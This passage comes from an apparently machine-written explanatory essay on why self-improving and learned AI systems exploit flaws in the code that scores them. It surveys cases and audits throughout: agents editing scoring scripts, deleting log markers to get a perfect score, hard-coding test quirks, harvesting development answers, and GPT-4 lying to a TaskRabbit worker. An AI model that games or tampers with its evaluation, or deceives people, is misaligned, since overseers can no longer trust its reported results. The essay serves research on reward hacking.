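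Exploits are probably rarer here than in simulated worlds. An update rule receives little information, often just gradients and a few statistics, and exploiting a bug in one task helps little when the rule has to do well on thousands. But a rule could still exploit a bug in code that all the tasks share, such as the loss calculation. A reinforcement learning rule could also favour a style of exploration that leads agents to bugs in their games, even if it can't store any particular bug. None of these studies tested for that.

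The researchers were mostly looking for poor transfer, and an exploit could easily be mistaken for it. If a rule relied on a data-loading bug, it would lose its advantage on a correct system, and its lower benchmark score would look like a failure to generalise. To tell the two apart, someone would have to suspect the bug, fix it and score the same rule again on the original tasks.

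## Do AI systems that redesign themselves exploit the systems that score them?

A learned update rule receives little information about its environment and can't change it, whereas a program that rewrites its own code has access to far more and may be able to reach the code that scores it. Researchers encountered this problem as early as the 1980s.

### EURISKO and heuristic H59

Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for new ideas in eight fields, including number theory, chip design and a naval fleet game. His earlier program, AM, had stalled because it couldn't discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up. EURISKO therefore treated heuristics as one more field to explore, writing new ones, trying them out and judging how useful they were.

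EURISKO stored everything it knew about, including its heuristics, as records with named entries. An entry called Worth gave the item's value as a number. Set union, for example, had a Worth of 650. The program also stored its own main loop as records. Lenat wanted it to improve its control code, but he reports that its attempts always resulted in bugs.

H59, a heuristic that EURISKO wrote, climbed to a Worth of nearly the maximum of 999. Whenever another rule produced a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics gained Worth from the discoveries credited to them, and nothing checked whether the credit was deserved. Lenat could not simply add a check, because the rules had access to all of the program's code, including any check he wrote. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the program could not change.

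This is an exploit in the sense used here, because Worth was the score and the unanticipated feature was a credit list that any rule could write to. The evidence is one researcher's account of one program, so it doesn't show how often such rules arise. But it does show that the problem can arise without language models, since EURISKO only had to produce many variants of its own rules and favour the ones with a high Worth.

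### Testing in place of proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later proposed a stricter design, the Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change would raise its expected utility. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that later systems test each change instead. Most now use the same kind of loop as the self-editing harnesses, in which a language model proposes an edited program, an evaluator runs and scores it, and the best versions become the starting point for further edits.

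A proof would cover everything its assumptions cover, whereas a test covers only what the evaluator measures.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies the loop to mathematics and other problems that a computer can score. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. In its usual mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for solutions, such as good ways of packing shapes, rather than writing the solutions directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and is scored on the best one it finds. These programs are learned optimisers in the loose sense, since an outer search found them and they search when they run.

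The user normally supplies the evaluator, the code that checks solutions. Georgiev and colleagues saw the system find loopholes in this code instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because the checker tested a condition at only a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the checker tests it at a thousand points. A function that dips below zero only between those points will pass, and it may well score higher than any function that obeys the rule. The system's usual mode makes this more likely, because one call to the language model starts a search that tries millions of candidates with little computation, and any of them might break the rule only where the checker doesn't test.

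Mathematicians can at least use exact methods to check the highest-scoring construction afterwards. For one of the 67 problems, a second AI system proved that AlphaEvolve's construction was correct, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could verify. AI agents that write software or carry out research rarely produce anything that people can check so completely.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of the versions descended from it. In each round, a version from the archive rewrites its own code, and the system tests the result on programming tasks. The idea is that an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at reprogramming itself. In the main experiment, the success rate on real software repairs rose from 20% for the first agent to 50% for the best one.

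In a side experiment, the team tried to fix a problem with the agents, which sometimes reported the results of tests they had never run. The team wrote a check that detected these invented results from markers in the agents' logs, and used it as the score. One version of the agent removed the markers, although the team had told it not to change them, and got a perfect score because the check had nothing left to detect. As with H59, the improvement came from changing the record on which the score depended.

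### An audit of released runs

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, examined the published records of five systems to find out how often agents that redesign themselves tamper with the systems that score them. They count a change as tampering if it breaks any of seven obligations. For example, a saved record must match the result it stands for, an agent must use only the files it is allowed to, and no required test may go missing. In their opening illustration, a large and mostly harmless change contains two lines that replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it.

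Nobody had labelled the real changes as honest or dishonest, so Wang and colleagues first tested possible auditors on planted cases. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, insert pairs of edits into real recorded changes. One edit in each pair broke an obligation, and the other did a similar job in the same place without breaking one. Claude Opus 5, the best of eight language models at judging individual edits, was right 90.4% of the time. Finding the bad edits inside a whole change was harder. For the audit itself, Wang and colleagues chose a much cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which found 74.9% of the planted bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

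Luna then read every step of the five systems' main runs. The table's last column gives the average number of findings that the final best agent inherited from its ancestors or added itself.

| System | What it changes | Steps with at least one finding | Findings per step | Findings in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Designs for new agents, written as code | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
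| HyperAgents | The agent and the procedure that improves it | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Its workspace, but not its harness | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | Workflows that link model calls | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 to 100 steps, and some findings from the first ten steps remained in the final agent. In HyperAgents, 59% of findings concerned the evaluation code, while in the Darwin Gödel Machine the largest group, 30%, concerned how results were recorded.

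These rates are much less alarming than they look, partly because the definition of tampering deliberately ignores both the model's intention and whether the change helped. Intention doesn't matter here, but a change that breaks a record-keeping rule without raising the score is not an exploit. A careless edit that stops saving part of a log could still count as tampering. Wang and colleagues are slightly inconsistent, because they introduce tampering as a change that raises measured performance without a real gain, then label cases without checking whether performance rose.

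The labels also come from a language model with a known error rate, and a step can contain many edits. If the auditor wrongly flags each harmless edit with probability $f$, the chance of at least one false alarm among $n$ harmless edits is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With $f = 0.063$, this is 28% for five edits and 48% for ten. The real false-alarm rate is probably lower, because the planted harmless edits were designed to resemble tampering and most ordinary edits don't. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted bad edits, which pushes the estimate the other way. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's real findings by hand, but the table still depends on Luna's judgement.

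The persistence of early findings also has two possible explanations. The loop may have kept those changes because they raised the score, or it may have kept an agent that was good for other reasons and happened to contain them. To find out, someone would have to remove a suspect edit from the final agent and score the agent again, much as Thompson fixed the cells of his circuit one at a time to see which ones mattered.

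So the audit is good evidence that these loops accept many changes a careful engineer would reject, and that nothing removes them later. It is much weaker evidence about how many of those changes are exploits.

### Agents that build other agents

A stricter test gives a much lower figure. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to build another agent that would do well in one of five areas, such as competition mathematics or repairing software. Each coding agent could submit its work for scoring on development problems as often as time allowed, but the final score came from a separate test set. A second, sealed-off container held the answers and ran the scoring, and the key to the test set entered the coding agent's container only after its time was up.

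Another language model then checked each run for eight kinds of cheating, such as stored answers, the use of forbidden models and interference with the scorer. It flagged five of the 117 runs (three for each of 39 combinations of model and area), or about 4%. None of the five raised its test score by cheating, because the isolation held.

At least three of the five flagged runs came from one model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and each scored the lowest of the model's three runs in its area. In mathematics, for example, the flagged run scored 0.017, while the other two scored 0.250 and 0.383. The model may have scored worse in these runs because it spent time getting round the development scorer instead of building a good agent, but three runs are too few to be sure.

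While Lu and colleagues were still developing the benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that the scoring service revealed too much when a submission failed, and used this to collect all 591 development questions in the science area with their answers. The agent found this feature while it was running, which the evolved circuits could not do. The answers were useless on the test set, which contained different questions, but the agent could have had a perfect final score if it had been based on the development questions.

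Lu and colleagues also tried to provoke cheating to check their auditor. When they told the models outright to find holes in the scoring system, the models nearly always refused. The team then withheld the access key that the newly built agent needed to call its model. This made the task almost impossible to do honestly, though nobody asked the models to cheat. In seven of eight trials the coding agent clearly broke the rules, and in the eighth it produced a valid agent anyway. The auditor and a human agreed on all eight. A model's refusal to cheat on request evidently doesn't predict what it will do when it has little chance of completing the task honestly.

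The 4% here and the 18–85% in the harness audit measure different things. Lu and colleagues counted whole runs in which an agent broke written rules it had been given, while Wang and colleagues counted single steps that contained any lapse in handling code, results or records. The audited systems could also rewrite parts of their own evaluation and record-keeping, which the agents in the Meta-Agent Challenge could not do.

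Isolation also matters because an agent's actions can affect more than its score. If a coding agent had open internet access during a test and its task depended on software maintained by a stranger, the stranger would be part of its environment, and the agent might raise its score by deceiving them. This could happen whether or not the agent was redesigning itself.

### A perfect score that was an artefact

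Protecting the scoring code doesn't prevent every exploit, because a search can also take advantage of which tasks are in the test. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for writing secure code. Each solution had to pass ordinary tests of whether it worked and withstand a known attack that the evaluator ran. They used 30 tasks for the search, 30 similar ones as a held-out test, and 30 with unfamiliar kinds of bug.

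One variant of Yu and colleagues' system got a perfect score on the search tasks, with every solution working and every attack blocked. The harness they started from did both on only 46.7% of the same tasks. But when they read the code the variant had written, they found that it was not secure.

Unlike the others, this variant let the language model that proposed changes read the evaluator's raw error messages, and its loop accepted any new version whose rate of working solutions had not fallen. All the usual protections were in place. The evaluation ran in an isolated container without a network connection, and the system restored the scoring files after every edit. Yu and colleagues therefore blame the acceptance rule, which relied on a score from the same tasks the model was trying to improve on.

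The researchers also removed the protections to see what would happen. The agent immediately edited the scoring script, and its reported score was then 100% on every measure. Lenat had reached the same conclusion from H59, that a program with access to its own scorer can't be trusted to leave it alone.

Yu and colleagues found a milder form of the problem when they ran the released code of the Darwin Gödel Machine on their tasks. Several of the agents it produced were hard-coded for peculiarities of the 30 search tasks. One assumed that every bug was the same type of memory error in the same part of a text decoder. Another tried a fixed sequence of repairs suited only to bugs that write outside the permitted memory. These agents survived selection because their assumptions were right often enough.

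The held-out results are what one would expect from such agents. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the share of solutions that withstood the attack, compared with the starting harness.

| Method and benchmark | Gain on the search tasks | Gain on tasks with unfamiliar bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SecRepoBench | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, BaxBench | 10.7 | 3.6 |
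| Harmony Harness, SecRepoBench | 36.6 | 20.0 |
| Harmony Harness, BaxBench | 21.4 | 10.7 |

The benchmarks are small enough that a single task is worth 3.3 points on the first and 3.6 on the second, although each reported score is an average over three runs. Yu and colleagues were also comparing a rival method with their own. They attribute their better result partly to a step that looks for hard-coded details and replaces them with something more general. The hard-coded assumptions are firmer evidence than the percentages, since anyone can see them in the agents' code.

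This counts as an exploit by the definition used here, because the search relied on a property of its environment that the designers didn't intend it to use, the narrow range of bugs in 30 tasks, and the score went up. The label is still partly a matter of taste, since the search found a real pattern in those tasks.

### Code that fails at the first attempt

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026), in *Survival is the Only Reward*, wanted to remove the score. They placed a small language model in a simulated computer network and told it to free up storage space. After each round, they retrained the model on those of its own attempts that had increased free space. This changes the model's weights instead of its harness, but the loop is otherwise similar. They argued that using a real physical resource rules out reward hacking because it leaves no stand-in measure for a system to exploit.

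The models did get better at freeing space. In one of the three lineages, the share of code blocks that eventually ran rose from 21% in the first round to 94% in the tenth. But the share that ran on the first attempt rose from 11% to 55% by the third round, then fell to zero in the sixth and stayed there. In the other two lineages, this share also ended at or near zero.

Dodgson and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to write code that would fail in an informative way. After an error, the program showed the model the error message and let it try again, up to three times. Failing therefore gave the model extra turns to explore. It also carried no penalty, because every step of a successful run received the same credit, including the steps that had failed. The designers had chosen equal credit to encourage debugging over several stages, and had not expected the models to cause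 errors on purpose.

A simpler possible explanation is that retraining taught the model to imitate failing first attempts, whether or not the error messages were useful. A run that works at once produces three examples for retraining, one for each stage of the task. A run with a failed attempt and a correction produces more, including the failed code. To compare the two explanations, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with retries allowed but failed attempts left out of the training data.

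Under either explanation, the behaviour came from a detail of the training set-up, not from the goal of freeing space. Removing the explicit score only moved the unanticipated features into the rules that decide which attempts count and by how much.

### A lineage in which reward hacking fell

The strongest evidence against the worry comes from Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI. Their system, AIDE², improves an agent that does machine-learning research by rewriting it. While the agent works on a task, it sees only a public score. When it has finished, the system scores its chosen solution on private data. A rewritten agent replaces the current one only if its average private score over all the tasks is higher. A trick that raises the public score therefore doesn't help an agent unless it also works on the private data. Every agent gets the same budget in dollars, so a rewrite can't win simply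 by spending more.

In an eight-day run without human help, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also equalled or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection.

Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on a type of task that the loop had never used. The agents had to write fast versions of kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and saw only how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers put the kernels into the training code of three neural networks and measured how much of the speed-up remained. They counted a case as reward hacking when a kernel did well on the measure the agent could see without a matching gain in real use.

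Across 38 combinations of kernel and network, the starting agent hacked in 55% of cases. The best agent from the first half of the run hacked in 39%, the same rate as the engineers' agent, and the final agent hacked in 32%. The selection process did not directly reward this decline. If self-improvement generally favoured agents that game their scores, the rate should have risen.

The result comes from one lineage in one run. If the percentages are simple counts, they correspond to about 21 cases at the start and 12 at the end, and the final agent beat the engineers' agent by about three cases. A two-score design is also less exposed to exploits than most, so the result can't be carried over to a loop that selects on the same score its agents can see. Even the final agent hacked quite often, in 32% of cases.

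It is also unclear what caused the fall, and Srikanth and colleagues don't claim to know which rewrite was responsible. One candidate is a sentence that the final agent adds to every request for code, reminding the model that private data will decide the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. If that is the cause, the loop did adapt to its evaluator, as the earlier cases would lead one to expect, by using a fact about how the scoring worked. Because the scoring was private, the best response to that fact was to do the task properly. The researchers also replayed another addition, a rule for avoiding solutions with a lucky high score, on past runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent handed in.

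One of the inherited changes in the seven accepted agents concerned the scoring itself. The private scoring script for one task crashed if a solution failed a single test case, which caused all the other test cases to be marked as failed too. The final agent contains a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired a broken evaluation that it might have exploited.

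However, the repair also helped the agent, because avoiding the crash earns a higher grade. Selection would have favoured the patch whether it made the scoring fairer or merely more generous. The repair also means that the agent's code could affect how its own private scoring ran. An auditor using a list like that of Wang and colleagues, which ignores intention and benefit, might well have marked this edit as tampering with the evaluation. Recognising it as a repair requires knowing that the script was faulty.

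## Why can designers not list these features in advance?

The faulty scoring script that AIDE² repaired and the movement command in hide-and-seek were both ordinary code, and someone who read them closely might have found the faults before the runs began. Designers still don't list everything a search might use, partly because people leave things out without noticing, and partly because real environments are large and the search is powerful.

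### Constraints that nobody writes down

People who describe a task leave out most of what they expect from whoever does it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people drafting a contract, who also lose part of what they want when they put it into terms others can act on. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) attributes gaps in contracts to mistakes, terms that are hard to enforce, and the effort of thinking through every case. A human contractor fills many of these gaps with custom and common sense. The physicists in Lausanne never banned the use of the tokamak's other coils because they thought the restriction was obvious.

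The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Unforeseen maximum*, describes how this goes wrong. A programmer chooses a score $U$ after thinking about some set of options. The option in that set with the highest expected score, $\pi_1$, is also good by the programmer's own standard, $V$, so $U$ looks safe. But the AI searches a different set, which contains $\pi_1$ and also an option $\pi_0$ that the programmer never considered, with

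$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1]$$

This is a problem if $\pi_0$ is much worse than $\pi_1$ by the standard $V$. Yudkowsky's example is a 2009 talk in which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for progress in compressing its sensory data, expecting this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead build a device that encrypts long runs of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, then compress to almost nothing, giving a huge gain in compression. He suspects that people miss such options because they look for normal, appealing ways to reach a goal.

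That was a thought experiment, but Peter Whidden ran into something similar when he trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red*. He told Dharna and colleagues that he rewarded the agent for reaching screens unlike any it had seen, so that it would explore. The agent left the first room and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens.

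If the only problem were a lack of common sense, a learner that had some should do better. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this in *Motif*, using NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that displays short messages such as "The door opens." They asked a language model, Llama 2, which message in each of half a million pairs was the better sign of progress. They then trained a small network to predict Llama 2's preferences and used that network's output as a reward for a reinforcement learning agent.

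NetHack players start with a pet, and an agent can score points by killing it. Agents trained on the game score killed it 99.4% of the time. Agents trained on a language model's preferences killed it 33.4% of the time, with large differences between runs, and still got a higher score. So the language model supplied a constraint that nobody had written down, though not reliably. Changing the prompt to favour combat made the reward encourage attacks on the pet.

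### More combinations than anyone can check

Missing common sense can't explain every case, because an environment also contains interactions that no sensible person would think of. FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, used a language model to write programs that solve exactly defined mathematical problems. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that some programs nevertheless altered their own inputs, or returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary decimals. FunSearch even found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match. Its designers were thinking of the mathematics, but the environment they built also included a programming language and a computer's memory.

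An image can also contain information that people cannot see. In 2017, Chu and colleagues studied CycleGAN, a system that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. The second photograph had to match the first, although a map shows far less detail. The network hid the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint to see. Black dots on a white roof reappeared in the second photograph, although that part of the map looked plain grey.

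Exploits often depend on several features at once, so designers could list every part of an environment and still miss exploits. Dharna and colleagues point out that Whidden's agent got stuck because it was rewarded for novelty, the environment contained random animation, and the agent saw raw pixels. Removing any one of the three would remove this exploit. An environment with 30 parts has 435 pairs of parts and 4,060 sets of three. Designers can dismiss most of these at a glance, so the totals don't prove that checking is impossible, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the time available to check them.

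### What happens after a patch

Designers could instead wait for exploits to appear and block them one at a time. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that this will often fail. If a search ranks $X$ highest and the designers penalise $X$, the next-best choice may be the option most similar to $X$ that avoids the penalty.

The article illustrates this with an imaginary AI that aims to make people happy. Its programmers penalise giving people heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise all listed drugs, and it starts to research a new one. They penalise forcing any mind-altering drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. Each new option appears only when the AI becomes more capable, so the system seems fine for a while after every patch.

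The argument holds only when the system is searching for whatever achieves some result, the options are too complicated for anyone to describe all the neighbours of $X$, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that no other square plays the same role. Chess has too many positions to check, but a program can recognise checkmate exactly, so nobody needs to keep patching the definition of winning.

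Arbital's *Edge instantiation* argues that the highest-scoring solution often lies at an extreme of what is possible. This would explain why new exploits tend to look as strange as earlier ones.

The evidence for an endless series of exploits is mixed. Dharna and colleagues say that the StarCraft agents learned to leave the zone where they controlled their units after researchers stopped them from farming recharging shields. But Jakob Foerster says the agents were already leaving the zone in the first experiments, so it's unclear whether one exploit replaced the other or whether two different reward schemes each led to its own exploit.

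Some patches seem to have held. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and his agent went on to explore the rest of the map. The hide-and-seek team closed off the endless plain but then encountered box-surfing. Successful patches make duller stories than failed ones, so the collections probably understate how often patching works.

Paul, a commenter on the Arbital article, accepted most of its argument but doubted that it would matter. He thought that maximising something and ruling out bad solutions with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", so reasonable people would not build advanced systems that way. Another participant bet in reply that systems trained on people's approval would also turn out to maximise something once someone worked out the details. They therefore disagreed about which systems people will build. The loops described so far, which keep whatever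 scores best and patch the scorer when something goes wrong, are the kind Paul considered doomed.

### A NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

A list of exploits can also go out of date when the search improves. NetHack's oracle task gives an agent a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in one branch of the dungeon. Before Klissarov and colleagues tried it, no method had made meaningful progress without learning from human demonstrations. They trained an agent on a weighted sum of two rewards:

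$$r_{\text{effective}} = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2\, r$$

Here $r$ is the environment's reward, $r_{\text{int}}$ comes from the language model's preferences, and the two $\alpha$s set their relative weights. Their 2023 paper reports success in about 30% of games. Dharna and colleagues, citing the version published in 2024, report 40%.

The team watched the games and saw that the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a hallucinogenic monster, which it killed and ate. A hallucinating player sees each monster as another, randomly chosen character. The agent normally attacked monsters, but now it stayed near one without attacking, at the risk of being attacked itself. If the agent survived and the effect lasted long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The code that checked for success relied on the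 character displayed next to the agent, so it recorded that the agent had succeeded.

Hallucination is a normal part of NetHack, and the code that checks for the Oracle is reasonable when the player is not hallucinating. To list this exploit in advance, a designer would have had to consider how the two interact.

An agent trained on the environment's reward alone didn't find the hallucination trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the effect "misalignment by composition", because each reward led to acceptable behaviour on its own but the combination did not. The language model's preferences taught the agent to fight and survive, and the environment's reward led it to use those skills to hallucinate. The messages that the language model rated highest also included offers to eat a corpse on the floor, which may have helped the agent find the trick.

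When the prompt was reworded with almost no change in meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. It would have been very hard to predict from the two prompts which one would lead to the exploit. The team also changed the task so that finding the Oracle while hallucinating no longer counted. The agent still succeeded, though less often, so in this case blocking the exploit seems to have led to the intended solution rather than a similar exploit.

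Dharna and colleagues conclude that more capable searches may find exploits that earlier ones missed, so nobody should assume that an environment is free of them. That seems right, although the comparison isn't clean, because Klissarov and colleagues changed the reward as well as the agent's abilities. The size of the language model also mattered, since an agent trained on the preferences of the 70-billion-weight model succeeded at the task much more consistently than agents trained on those of the 7-billion and 13-billion versions.

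Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study by Pan and colleagues from the same year, which built flawed rewards by hand for several environments. Optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some runs, the flawed and true rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the flawed one kept rising, so a test before the collapse would have shown nothing wrong. Skalse and colleagues also mention Half-Cheetah, a widely studied simulated runner. In 2021, a better-tuned method taught it to cartwheel, which beat all earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

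Greater ability doesn't always lead to more exploits. OpenAI researchers trained agents to play *Minecraft*, first by having them imitate videos of people playing and then with rewards. Because of a flaw in the reward code, an agent that clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed its inventory at the right moment could make the item seem to appear, and get the reward without crafting anything. Agents that had imitated all kinds of play exploited this flaw and never learned to make a pickaxe. Agents that had imitated only the opening minutes, when players craft basic tools, did not exploit it. The researchers thought these agents were already good enough at real crafting to reach the larger rewards that need real tools. The rate of reward hacking in AIDE² also fell as the agent improved. Whether a stronger search exploits a flaw probably depends on whether the flaw earns more reward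 than doing the task.

### Two theorems about leaving things out

Designers often can't avoid an incomplete score even when they know exactly what they want. Winning NetHack is easy to detect, but it happens so rarely that rewarding only a win gives an agent nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore reward the game score instead, but in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

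Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world in which the attributes a person values compete for limited resources, and a robot's score depends on only some of those attributes. They prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute the score includes.

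Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The person values their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only the first two in the score, because the others are hard to measure. Suppose that none can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

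| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Robot's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises before it falls, so early results look encouraging.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their second theorem that, roughly, the loss has no limit if an attribute missing from the score can fall without limit and gains elsewhere can't keep making up for it. Skalse and colleagues describe this as a world in which each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before and requires giving up more to get. The theorem also assumes that the score never changes and that the robot eventually maximises it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by continuing to update the score.

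Skalse and colleagues ask when a simplified reward is safe, meaning that raising it can never lower the true reward. A safe reward is the opposite of a "hackable" one, as defined earlier. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic wrongly ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no two plans come out in the wrong order, so it looks safe.

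That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under the simplified reward and is truly worth 1, but always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 and is truly worth 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, a reward is safe in this sense only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This remains true even among only the policies that score well. For any finite list of policies, however, at least one pair of rewards is safe without meeting either condition. Whether a particular reward has a useful simplification still depends on further conditions.

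This theorem is less alarming than it sounds. A search will not necessarily hack a hackable reward, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

Both theorems are about flaws in the objective. They compare scores within one environment whose rules are fixed, so they can't be used to predict how often a simulator will let agents ride on boxes. The proof by Skalse and colleagues assumes that each policy visits situations with fixed frequencies. Those frequencies change if the physics does, so the result doesn't automatically hold under different physics. The first theorem fits the tokamak, because mechanical strain mattered to the physicists and was missing from the score. It doesn't apply to the evolved radio, whose designer was wrong about the physical surroundings.

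### Foreseeing kinds of failure

Designers may not need to foresee particular exploits if they can foresee kinds of exploit. Security engineers, for example, treat all input from strangers as dangerous without predicting each attack on a program.

Two of Dharna and colleagues' cases support this reply. In ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of filling an archive with every combination of skills. In one experiment, the first model began its code with comments falsely stating that a simple script needed skills such as tree traversal. The second model repeated these claims in its labels, so the archive seemed to fill up. Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, but it also found prompts that confused the model judging those answers. Both exploits worked through text that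 the search controlled and the judging model read. A designer who had thought of that route could have guarded it without predicting the false comments.

In practice, designers may foresee a kind of problem without foreseeing every instance of it. Layzell expected stray signals and blocked the mains hum, but not the radio waves from nearby computers. The developers of The AI Scientist said its attempts to extend its time limit were easy to spot, but only after the attempts had happened. Dharna and colleagues write that experienced researchers already expect most reward functions to have loopholes, but expecting loopholes doesn't show where they are. A fair test would ask designers to list kinds of failure before a search, then count how many of the exploits found fit the list. The collected cases can't replace this test because they leave out exploits that designers foresaw and prevented.

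Designers can completely specify some domains, such as chess, tic-tac-toe and much of mathematics. But a complete description of the problem may still leave out parts of the environment as built. FunSearch had a precisely defined problem and still found the answer in the computer's memory.

The reply is therefore most convincing for simulators that people wrote, because every interaction comes from code that they can read and run again. The published cases also fall into a few recurring kinds, such as boundaries, resets, forces with no cause and success checks that measure the wrong thing. The reply is less convincing for learned simulators. Designers can easily predict that these will make errors in unfamiliar situations, but that category covers almost everything outside the training data.

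Physical devices have no code to read. Engineers know the main kinds of interaction, such as heat, shared power supplies, radio and mechanical strain, and the Lausanne physicists could presumably have named the dangerous coils at once if asked. But few people would think to ask about a soldering iron on the next bench. Knowing these kinds of interaction helps designers decide what to shield or vary during testing, but it won't give them a full list of features.

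The reply is weakest for systems with internet access, because their environment includes other people and keeps changing after the designers finish their list. In a safety test of GPT-4, researchers suggested that the model hire someone through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. They also supplied the account and carried out the model's commands. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers had proposed using a person, but the model produced the lie without being told to. Designers could list "influencing people" as a kind of failure, but that category includes nearly everything that people can do for a system or give it access to. Such a broad category mainly helps designers decide which connections to withhold, and the system may need any of those connections for its work.

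## What becomes harder when the learner itself was found by search?

In ordinary reward hacking, one search raises one score and produces a fixed policy. Designers who see the policy behaving strangely can change the score or the environment and train again. If the search produces a learner, that learner may have picked up aims that nobody gave it, and it can keep changing after its designers have finished testing it. The designers also have to decide whether to correct the learner, the search that produced it, or both.

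### Aims that training cannot tell apart

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes a case in which the evolved systems had to be learners. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks whose connections could change during their lifetimes. Each network met a series of objects and received a reward or a punishment for eating them. The researchers randomly changed which objects were poisonous every generation, so that each network would have to learn this for itself. Some networks scored highly while ignoring most of what they could sense. Food and poison had always alternated, so these networks did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Randomising the order solved the problem.

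The score could not distinguish a network that learned which objects were poisonous from one that learned to alternate. Hubinger and colleagues make a general argument of this kind about mesa-optimisers, which search internally for ways to achieve an objective. They write the relationship between the two levels as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

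Here $O_{\text{base}}$ is the outer score, $O_{\text{mesa}}$ is the learner's own objective, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy that best achieves that objective. The outer search scores only the policy, so two learners with different objectives get the same score whenever their policies agree on the training tasks.

In one example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things do equally well in these mazes, but not in mazes where the doors are blue. In another example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the agent is rewarded only for the light. The training data contain enough information to show that the light matters, because the reward arrives with the light and not with the press. But the search can't use this information, because an agent that values presses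 and an agent that values light will both press the button as often as they can.

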